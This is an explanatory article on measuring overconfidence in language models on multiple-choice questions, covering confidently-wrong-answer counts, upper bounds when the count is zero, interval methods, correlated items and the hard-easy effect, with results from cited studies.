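# Measuring Overconfidence in Language Models on Multiple-Choice Questions, and Why Zero Confidently Wrong Answers Can Say Little

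## What a count of confidently wrong answers records

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and multiple-choice questions are a common way to test its knowledge. If the model also states how sure it is of each answer, the tester can compare its confidence with its results and look for overconfidence, which is more confidence than the results justify. Psychologists made this comparison with people decades before it was possible with machines. The simplest summary of such a test is the number of wrong answers the model was very sure of. That number is sometimes zero, and interpreting a zero requires knowing how the count works.

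### The basic terms

An *item* is one multiple-choice question with its options and its *answer key*, the option the test makers recorded as correct. An example of a four-option item is "Which planet is nearest the Sun: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars, (D) Earth?" with the key B. Blind guessing gets such items right 25% of the time. *Stated confidence* is the model's reported probability, from 0 to 100%, that its chosen answer is correct. A model that replies "B, 90%" has a stated confidence of 90% on that item.

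*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: if a model gives 100 answers at 80% and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, a study of medical questions, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{y}_i = y_i \mid c_i = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to item $i$, $y_i$ the key and $c_i$ the confidence. The equation has to hold for every $p$ between 0 and 1.

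*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy when the difference is positive. A model with a mean confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75% is overconfident by 15 points. With a mean confidence of 70% and the same accuracy, it would be underconfident by 5. Because this is a difference between averages, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. For example, if a model gives half its answers at 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives the other half at 60% and gets 70% right, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 77.5%. Its overconfidence is therefore zero, even though it is miscalibrated by 10 points at both confidence levels.

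### The count and what moves it

A *confidently wrong answer* is a wrong answer whose confidence is at or above a threshold that the tester has fixed. For $n$ items and a threshold $t$, the count is

$$K_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i \text{ and } c_i \geq t],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Current papers usually divide the count by $n$ and give the result a name of their own, such as the "Unsafe Confident Error Rate" of Tahermazandarani and colleagues. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, call theirs the High-Confidence Error Rate. They put 60 cases in Indian contract law to three consumer chatbots and counted wrong verdicts with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The rates were 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, which is 19, 9 and 4 cases.

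It helps to write the same count as a product:

$$K_t = n \times (1 - a) \times h_t.$$

Here $a$ is accuracy and $h_t$ is the share of wrong answers that the model gave with confidence at or above the threshold $t$. A model that answers 200 items with 80% accuracy makes 40 errors, and if a quarter of those have confidence at or above $t$, the count is 10. The count therefore depends on accuracy, the model's reported confidence, the threshold and the number of items, and a reader can't tell from the count alone which of them produced it.

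Results on medical examination questions show how much this matters. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 1,273 four-option questions to 13 "decision models", which are built to choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. Five of the 13 are enough to show the pattern. Their numbers of wrong answers are calculated from their accuracies.

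| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Answers at 0.90 or above | Confidently wrong | Error rate among answers at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 88.30% | 149 | 877 | 15 | 1.71% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.23% | 188 | 1,042 | 77 | 7.39% |
| Clef | 84.76% | 194 | 832 | 28 | 3.37% |
| Solar Decide | 82.64% | 221 | 1,017 | 110 | 10.82% |
| Kev 4B | 67.71% | 411 | 199 | 6 | 3.02% |

Kev 4B was the least accurate model in the study, with 411 errors, but it had the fewest confidently wrong answers because it rarely reported a probability of 0.90 or more for any answer, right or wrong. A reader who saw only the number of confidently wrong answers would rank it first. Mercury Decide and Clef made almost the same number of errors, but Mercury Decide had nearly three times as many confidently wrong answers because it reported high probabilities more often.

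A model's reported confidence can also depend on the tester's instructions. John and colleagues told the chatbots to answer as a senior jurist of Supreme Court rank and to give a definitive verdict. They warn that this framing may have raised confidence, and that their rate describes performance under that framing rather than a fixed trait of the model.

The threshold for counting a wrong answer as confident is a choice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by models from six laboratories, uses 80 out of 100, describes this cut-off as the author's choice, and plots every wrong answer so that readers can apply another. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also uses 0.80, but it measures confidence by how strongly repeated answers concentrate on one option, so the two cut-offs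 are not equivalent. Near any threshold, small changes in confidence can change the count. In the tests by Freyer and colleagues, JEV gave exactly the same probability for its chosen answer in all three runs on only 45% of the items. The typical change was about 0.015, but with a threshold of 0.90, a wrong answer given at 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next would be counted only the second time.

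The expected number of confidently wrong answers is the rate multiplied by $n$. At the rates in the table, Mercury Decide would give about three confidently wrong answers on average in a 50-item test, JEV would give 0.6 and Kev 4B would give 0.2.

Accuracy means agreement with the answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports an item from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, that all four tested models answered with D although the key lists B. Scoring decisions can also change the result substantially. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 72% of the wrong answers with a numeric confidence had a confidence above 80 under the original scoring. After a provisional review of which answers were actually wrong, the share fell to about 50%.

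A well-calibrated model also makes confident errors, since 5% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence should be wrong. The count of confident errors therefore has to be compared with the number implied by the model's reported probabilities. JEV gave 877 answers at 0.90 or above, with a mean probability of 0.982, which implies about 16 errors. It made 15, which is no sign of overconfidence. Solar Decide gave 1,017 answers in the same range, with a mean of 0.979, which implies about 21 errors. It made 110, most of which reflect overconfidence.

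### Why testers count these errors

People use the count despite this mixture mainly because a wrong answer at 95% confidence gives no warning that it may be wrong, unlike one at 55%. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) compares the situation to a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a student hesitated, and so misses errors made without hesitation. Automatic review can miss errors in the same way. If a clinic accepted every answer at 0.90 or above and sent the rest to a doctor, the confidently wrong answers would be exactly the errors that no doctor saw.

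Such a filter depends on how well the model's confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. On 456 synthetic questions in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence scored 0.617 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A second reason is that confident errors are usually said to mislead readers the most. The evidence for this is suggestive but mixed. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. The difference was small but statistically significant, with ratings of about 5.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.5 to 5.7 when the system's certainty was low. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* offers more direct evidence. People who received wrong advice were right 40.4% of the time when the advice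 came with high confidence and 45.1% when it came with low confidence. But the scenarios also differed in other ways, and the relevant test fell short of significance (p = .066).

Users also can't be counted on to learn from experience which model to distrust. Across four experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people changed how much they relied on a model only when the experimenters told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

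In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), however, an AI system judged whether speakers were lying, and people's judgements lay further from its accusations the more confident it was. With the less accurate system, the mean distance grew from about 6 points for an indecisive accusation to nearly 40 for a very confident one. Some of that growth may come from how distance is measured, since anyone who stays near the middle of the scale ends up far from an extreme judgement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence always persuades people. The case for counting confident errors is therefore strongest where a threshold determines which answers are reviewed, and weaker where it relies on people believing confident answers, because whether they do depends on the task.

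### The question in its original form

The measure goes back to research on human judgement. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked how often people are wrong when they are certain that they are right. According to the summary in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the 1977 study covered a variety of question and response formats, and the answers that people endorsed with absolute certainty, a probability of 1.00, were wrong about 20% of the time. The participants were confident enough to risk money on their certainty, which makes it harder to dismiss "100%" as a loose way of saying "fairly sure".

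This research often uses two-option questions. One item from Koriat and colleagues asked whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and then wrote down a probability between .5 and 1.0, since even a pure guess between two options has an even chance of being right. The pattern was similar at slightly lower confidence, where only about 75% of the answers given at .90 were correct. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, from the same line of research, reports the same figure and specifies that people are usually overconfident on questions of *moderate difficulty*. On easy questions the pattern can reverse, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

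Koriat and colleagues had people write out reasons for and against both options before choosing one. Calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers given with a confidence of .9 or 1.0. A tester who has time to examine only one part of the scale therefore has some reason to choose the top.

The 20% figure is the share of wrong answers among the answers given with certainty, whereas the modern rates divide by all the items in the test. The choice of denominator can change a ranking. Kev 4B's six confident errors are 0.5% of all its items and JEV's fifteen are 1.2%, so Kev 4B ranks ahead. Among the answers each model gave at 0.90 or above, the error rate is 3.0% for Kev 4B and 1.7% for JEV, so JEV ranks ahead. Answering the question that Fischhoff and his colleagues asked requires the second pair of rates, which readers can calculate only if the tester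 reports how many confident answers there were.

The early experimenters also had many errors to study. Koriat and colleagues built their question sets so that people would get about 64% of items right on average and roughly a third wrong.

### A test with no confidently wrong answers

Suppose a tester gives a language model 50 four-option knowledge questions and sets the confidence threshold at 90% in advance. The model answers 48 correctly. It states 95% confidence for 40 answers, all of which are right. It states less than 90% for the other ten, of which eight are right and two are wrong, so the number of confidently wrong answers is zero.

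In the product above, $n$ is 50, the error rate is 4%, and the share of errors stated at or above the threshold is zero out of two. The model is not overconfident on average either. Its accuracy is 96%, and its mean confidence over the whole test would be below 94% even if the ten remaining confidences were all just under 90%, so it is underconfident on this set by more than two points.

This result could mean that the model's stated confidence drops on items it is liable to get wrong, and would drop in the same way on harder material. It could also mean that the test was too easy to reveal overconfidence, and that the model states 95% for most questions and would keep doing so where many of its answers were wrong. The result fits both explanations because they make different predictions only for items the model gets wrong, and it got two of these 50 items wrong.

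## How much a zero can rule out

A short test can easily miss an error that a model makes regularly. A model that gives a confidently wrong answer on one item in 30 would give none on a 50-item test about 18% of the time. A zero is therefore compatible with a range of underlying rates, which narrows as the number of items increases.

### The largest rate that fits a zero

Let $p$ be the probability of a confidently wrong answer on any one trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of no such answer on one trial is $1-p$, and the probability of none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls as $p$ rises. Setting it to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero:

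$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Statisticians call $p_{\max}$ the exact 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than $p_{\max}$, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce zero confidently wrong answers. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below $p_{\max}$, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

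We can estimate $p_{\max}$ without a calculator. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p_{\max} \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 trials, though even at 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact 14%. With two trials it gives an impossible 150%, so very small samples need the exact formula.

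Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series to 120 in 1,000 for the smallest, which is 30 times as high.

### Three denominators for the same zero

In the 50-item example, the model stated 95% confidence in 40 answers, all correct, and less than 90% in its two wrong answers. The tester could count all 50 items, the 40 answers at 95% or the 2 wrong answers as the trials, depending on what they want to know.

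| Trials | $n$ | 95% upper bound | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 50 | 5.8% | How often does the model give a confidently wrong answer to items like these? |
| Confident answers | 40 | 7.2% | When the model is confident, how often is it wrong? |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 78% | When the model is wrong, how often is it confident? |

The figure for all items helps in planning for the errors that users will see. It means that up to 58 answers per 1,000 similar questions could be confidently wrong. Kev 4B's results showed that a low figure here is weak evidence about overconfidence.

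The error rate among confident answers measures overconfidence directly. A calibrated model would be wrong on 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the error rate here is 7.2%, so the test rules out more than about two percentage points of overconfidence at this level, but only for questions like the ones tested.

The share of wrong answers given with high confidence matters most for choosing between the two explanations of the zero, but we can learn almost nothing about it from two errors. Even if the model gave three quarters of its wrong answers at 90% confidence or above, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that both errors fell below that threshold. A tester would need five errors, all below the threshold, to bring the upper bound on that share under 50%, and 29 to bring it under 10%. At the example's error rate of 4%, collecting 29 errors would take about 725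 items. If the model got a third of the items wrong, it would take about 87.

All three bounds also assume the tester fixed the threshold before seeing the results. A tester who sets it afterward, just above the most confident wrong answer, will always count zero confidently wrong answers, and the calculation no longer applies.

### Why the usual error bar fails at zero

Many testers would use a different formula. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, recommends reporting a standard error with each test score and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal distribution. For an observed proportion $\hat{p}$, the standard error is

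$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

When $\hat{p}$ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval is 0% plus or minus 0% regardless of the number of trials. That would mean complete certainty even after two trials.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, treat this as the most visible example of a wider problem. They argue that CLT intervals work for tests with thousands of items but are usually too narrow for the small specialised tests that are becoming common. To check this, they simulated tests with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the 95% CLT intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained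 it even less often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short. It also can't measure uncertainty when there are no wrong answers, because every resample of 40 correct answers contains 40 correct answers.

They recommend two alternatives. The first is the Wilson interval, whose upper limit after zero events is $z^2/(n+z^2)$ with $z = 1.96$. The second is a Bayesian interval, calculated by starting with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely and updating on the results. The table shows both for the example, along with the exact bound.

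| Method | 0 of 50 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT interval, upper limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact bound, one-sided | 5.8% | 7.2% | 78% |
| Exact interval, two-sided | 7.1% | 8.8% | 84% |
| Wilson interval | 7.1% | 8.8% | 66% |
| Bayesian interval, uniform prior | 7.0% | 8.6% | 71% |

The two exact rows differ because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After a zero, the lower limit is 0 and the true rate cannot be below it, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out. Readers comparing bounds from different papers need to know which kind each paper reports. For example, *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a 2026 study of advice from language models, gives an upper limit of 5.6% for 0 of 65 responses. This is the Wilson limit, whereas the one-sided exact bound would be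 4.5%.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that CLT intervals are adequate when their assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to know in advance when a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. There seems to be no published rebuttal, and later comparisons mostly agree with them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals for right-or-wrong data contained the true value 95.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the bootstrap and 83.7% for an interval based on the t-distribution, a close relative of the CLT interval. Bowyer and colleagues also consider the exact interval too wide in practice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) differs on this detail, calling the extra width a modest drawback and treating the choice among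 the non-CLT methods as largely a matter of taste.

The Bayesian method calls for more caution at zero than their main simulation suggests. That simulation favoured the method by drawing the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. They also tested other distributions, though, and found that the method still generally did at least as well as the CLT. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the starting assumption, or prior, matters more than usual when the count is zero. With a count of zero in 10 trials, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral give 95% upper limits from almost zero to 23.8%.

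They prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. In their example, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, which radiologists give before a scan. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. Prior knowledge might not be as reassuring for a language model, since the studies described earlier found rates of confident error from 0.5% to 31.7%.

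Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as the best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% if they used the average rate implied by what they knew about the test. The seemingly cautious bound made the disorder look about a third as likely as the average rate did.

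### Comparing the explanations

A *likelihood ratio* compares two explanations of the zero, which an upper bound on the rate does not do. It divides the probability of the result under the first explanation by its probability under the second. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the items are so easy that any competent model gets 99% of its confident answers right. The probability of no errors in 40 confident answers is then $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67. This probability is the same whether the model is calibrated or badly overconfident on harder material. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a result of zero errors is no evidence about which kind of model it is.

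Suppose the items are hard enough for calibrated and overconfident models to differ. If a calibrated model gives 40 answers at 95% confidence, the probability that it makes no errors is $0.95^{40}$, or about 0.13. The table compares this with the probabilities for models that are overconfident to different degrees.

| Accuracy on answers given at 95% | Probability of no errors in 40 | Ratio in favour of calibration |
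|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.015 | 9 |
| 85% | 0.0015 | 86 |
| 75% | 0.00001 | 12,800 |

Zero confidently wrong answers is overwhelming evidence against the model being right only 75% of the time, and useful but far from conclusive evidence against it being right 90% of the time.

In practice the tester doesn't know which of these situations applies, and even a small doubt about the items has a large effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the items were easy enough for either kind of model to get 99% right, and a 90% chance that they would separate a calibrated model from one that is right 75% of the time. The probability of a zero is then

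$$0.1 \times 0.67 + 0.9 \times 0.13 \approx 0.18$$

for the calibrated model and about 0.067 for the overconfident one, because the second term almost vanishes. The ratio falls from 12,800 to 2.7. If the chance that the items were easy is only 1%, the ratio is still no higher than 20. An overconfident model would almost never get a zero on discriminating items, so if it does get one, the items were probably easy. Adding more items from the same source doesn't remove that possibility. The tester needs separate evidence that the items were hard enough.

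### When a zero is too good

A long enough run without confident errors is evidence that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should get about 10 of 200 answers wrong at 95% confidence, and would get all 200 right only about once in 28,500 tests. If it does get all 200 right, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.5%, so its accuracy on these items is at least 98.5% and it is underconfident by at least 3.5 points.

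When a model states 95% confidence and makes no errors, it takes at least 59 answers to bring the upper bound on its error rate below 5% and so rule out overconfidence. With fewer answers, some overconfidence remains possible. But a bound below 5% also rules out calibration, because a calibrated model would be wrong 5% of the time. At 99% stated confidence, the minimum rises to 299 answers, and a calibrated model would get 200 right in a row about 13% of the time.

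In the 50-item example, the 40 confident answers implied only two errors, so finding none is unremarkable. Finding none when 10 were expected shows that the model is right more than 95% of the time on this material when it reports 95% confidence. It doesn't show that the model is underconfident in general, because accuracy tends to fall faster than confidence as items get harder.

### Answers that do not count as separate trials

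All these calculations assume independent trials, but the easiest ways to lengthen a test violate that assumption. Suppose the tester runs the 50 items 10 times and the model answers identically each time. The tester now has 400 confident answers without an error, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.75% instead of 7.2%. But the extra runs only show the tester that the model's answers to these 50 items are stable, and provide no information about any other item.

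*Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested language models on a single written scenario, with 30 runs per condition, and some behaviours never appeared. The Wilson interval for 0 of 30 runs reaches 11.4%. The paper states that such intervals describe variation between runs and can't support conclusions about other scenarios.

Treating repeated trials as independent can make error bars far too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of related trials, rather than treating every trial as independent, made the intervals for individual models typically 4.1 times as wide and the interval for all models combined 7.6 times as wide.

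Reworded copies of an item raise the same difficulty in a milder form. A model that knows which planet is nearest the Sun will probably answer correctly in ten different wordings, and a model with a false belief may get all ten wrong. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*,

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of items from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent items they are worth. If $\rho$ is 0, every item counts in full. If it is 1, ten copies count as one.

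Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested one small language model on school mathematics problems, with many versions of each template. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 versions of each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about the same width, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

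If the 40 confident answers in the example came from 10 facts in four wordings each, a correlation of 0.74 would give a design effect of 3.2. The answers would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 7.2% to about 21%. These estimates are rough, because the correlation for confident errors on knowledge questions could be quite different.

Items that share only a broad source lose much less information. Qiu also analysed a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. Even with that low correlation, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Knowledge questions on one subject may behave more like these tasks than like reworded copies, but a tester would need data to check.

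Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. In small tests, neither the ordinary CLT interval nor the version corrected for grouping achieved the right coverage. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups achieved it at every sample size.

When a test finds zero confidently wrong answers, the correlation can't be estimated from its results, because they are all the same. Forty correct answers look identical whether they reflect 40 separate pieces of knowledge or 10. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same test or from a pilot study with several items from each of at least 15 sources. A tester without such data can be cautious and count each fact once, however many times the model was asked about it.

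## Whether the items were hard enough to produce errors

Even 50 fully independent items are a weak test of overconfidence if the model knows nearly all the answers. In the example, the model got 96% of the items right and was underconfident by more than two points. People tend to be underconfident on tests that easy and overconfident on harder ones, and many language models have shown the same pattern. A good result on easy items may therefore be due more to how easy the items are than to the model.

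### How difficulty changes overconfidence

The hard-easy effect appears when confidence responds less than accuracy to the difficulty of the items. Suppose that a judge's mean confidence is 75% on a test where the judge gets 75% right, and that on other tests it moves only half as far as accuracy does. If $a$ is accuracy and $\bar{c}$ is mean confidence, then

$$\bar{c} = 0.75 + 0.5\,(a - 0.75).$$

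| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| 85% | 80% | −5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 65% | 70% | +5 points |
| 55% | 65% | +10 points |

The judge follows the same rule in every row, and only the items differ. A tester would correctly measure 10 points of underconfidence on the easiest set and 10 points of overconfidence on the hardest.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this pattern in people in 1977, in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* They found overconfidence on general knowledge items when people got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfidence when people got more than that right, according to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000). Koriat and colleagues built question sets that were hard by this standard, with about 64% correct answers. With easier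 questions, they might have found little overconfidence to study.

### The statistical objection

Several researchers argue that much of this pattern comes from the way we calculate overconfidence. If they are right, almost any judge, even a perfect one, would show it, and we would learn little about a language model by finding it there.

Part of the argument is that a lucky score raises observed accuracy and so lowers measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four sets of results in which true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75%. By chance, observed accuracy is 80% in two sets and 70% in the other two. The high-scoring sets therefore show 5 points of underconfidence and the low-scoring sets show 5 points of overconfidence, although all four are equally difficult.

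The ends of the confidence scale have a similar effect. On the 50% to 100% scale of a two-option test, people who get every item right can't be overconfident, and people who get half of them right can't be underconfident. If people make random errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number, errors at either end can only move the number toward the middle of the scale. Someone who is certain may write 95%, and someone who is guessing may write 55%. This lowers mean confidence on easy sets and raises it on hard ones.

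In the extreme case, people spread their confidence ratings evenly over the scale regardless of the question. Their mean confidence is then always 75%, so they are overconfident when accuracy is below 75% and underconfident when it is above. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found this crossover. This also suggests that 75% is not a general boundary between easy and hard items, because the scale for four-option items runs from 25% to 100%, with a midpoint of 62.5%.

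In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) drew attention to noise in confidence judgements. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, extreme values of one tend to go with less extreme values of the other. Noise raises some lower confidences to 100%, so some answers given at 100% will be wrong even if the underlying judgements are unbiased.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-option knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect almost disappeared once they controlled for the ends of the scale and for luck in the scores. They concluded that these studies gave very little support for a bias in how people think. They also found that it mattered whether researchers had sampled the questions or selected them, even when the questions were equally difficult.

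Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Across a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

$$\operatorname{cov}(a,\ \bar{c}-a) = \operatorname{sd}(a)\,\big[\operatorname{sd}(\bar{c})\operatorname{corr}(a,\bar{c}) - \operatorname{sd}(a)\big],$$

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. A negative covariance means that overconfidence falls as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. The covariance is negative whenever $\operatorname{sd}(\bar{c})\operatorname{corr}(a,\bar{c})$ is smaller than $\operatorname{sd}(a)$. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, it is enough for mean confidence to vary less than accuracy from test to test.

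A student who rushes through the experiment and writes down arbitrary numbers meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. So does a judge who reports the exact chance of being right on every item, because luck still affects the scores. On a typical two-option test, random error in the reported confidence would need a variance of at least 0.167 to remove the effect, but estimates of this variance in people range from 0.015 to 0.03. Merkle concludes that the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

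This proof concerns only the direction of the effect, so the size can still be informative. The judge who is calibrated on every item can appear overconfident only by luck, and the effect of luck shrinks as tests get longer. If the chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the formula implies typical deviations of about 6 points on a 50-item test and 1.3 points on a 1,000-item test. Luck therefore can't explain 30 points of overconfidence on a test of several hundred items.

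A simulation in Dorst (2020), *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, shows how a perfectly rational judge can produce the same pattern. The judge sees coins with different biases and always reports the true probability that each will land heads. Dorst ran many simulated tests and sorted them by score. On tests where 75% of the predictions came true, the judge's mean confidence was 75%. It rose only to 77% on tests where 90% came true, and fell only to 72.7% on tests where 60% did. The judge could see when a test contained many uncertain coins but couldn't foresee an unlucky run.

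Only about 0.06% of tests in the simulation had scores as low as 60%, but such scores are common on real tests. Several dozen people who took Dorst's own three-question quiz got 44% right, with a mean confidence of 64%. Dorst accepts this as a reason to doubt that the simulation resembles real tests, so luck of this kind probably explains only a small part of the effect.

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023), the published version of the paper, argues more broadly that we should expect rational people to be miscalibrated on some sets of questions, such as trick questions or the questions they got wrong. On the questions they got wrong, accuracy is 0% by definition and confidence is always higher. The paper therefore argues that we should compare people with a rational judge who takes the same test, rather than with perfect calibration. For the same reason, testers who sort items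 into easy and hard according to whether the model got them right will find overconfidence on the hard ones, however good the model is.

How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a clinic accepts answers given with 95% confidence and 40% of them are wrong, the harm to patients is the same whether the cause is noise, misleading evidence or a bias. The objection matters more to someone who wants to explain the errors. It also makes good results on easy items less reassuring, because if nearly every kind of judge looks underconfident on easy items, underconfidence there is poor evidence that a model is cautious.

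### Language models on easy and hard question sets

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, using six question sets. On most sets, the model reasoned briefly, gave an answer and stated how likely the answer was to be right. On the three multiple-choice sets, it gave a probability for every option, and the researchers treated the option with the highest probability as its answer. They rescaled any probabilities that did not add up to 1.

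The table gives averages over the 11 models, calculated from the results for each model.

| Question set | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science questions, four options | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
| SAT reading: questions on a passage, four options | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |
| BoolQ: true-or-false questions | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
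| LSAT analytical reasoning: logic puzzles, five options | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| LifeEval: predictions of age at death | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
| HaluEval: judging answers supplied by the researchers | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |

In HaluEval, unlike in the other sets, the models didn't choose the answers. Its "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were right, so it doesn't measure how hard the items were.

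Michael and colleagues report overall mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting their detailed results by the number of items gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of nine points. That gap depends on the mix of questions. About two thirds of the items come from BoolQ and HaluEval, and the models were overconfident on both. A study with the same models and mostly SciQ questions would have found underconfidence.

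The BoolQ result is hard to explain by the limits of the confidence scale alone. Random errors that pull confidence toward the middle of the scale should make models underconfident on two-option questions when they get 82% right, but ten of the 11 models were overconfident. Whatever causes the hard-easy effect in these models, they also seem to generally tend toward high confidence.

The models averaged 58.6% on the LSAT puzzles, but none scored close to that. Four models got between 95% and 97% of the puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The table gives accuracy followed by mean confidence for five of the eleven models.

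| Model | SciQ | SAT reading | LSAT reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% / 92% | 93% / 79% | 36% / 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% / 95% | 92% / 86% | 38% / 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% / 92% | 99% / 83% | 45% / 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 95% | 99% / 93% | 97% / 98% |
| o3 | 98% / 83% | 98% / 76% | 97% / 82% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, where it got 36% right, than on the reading questions, where it got 93% right. Both Llama models in the study were also more confident on the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell on the puzzles, but by far less than its accuracy.

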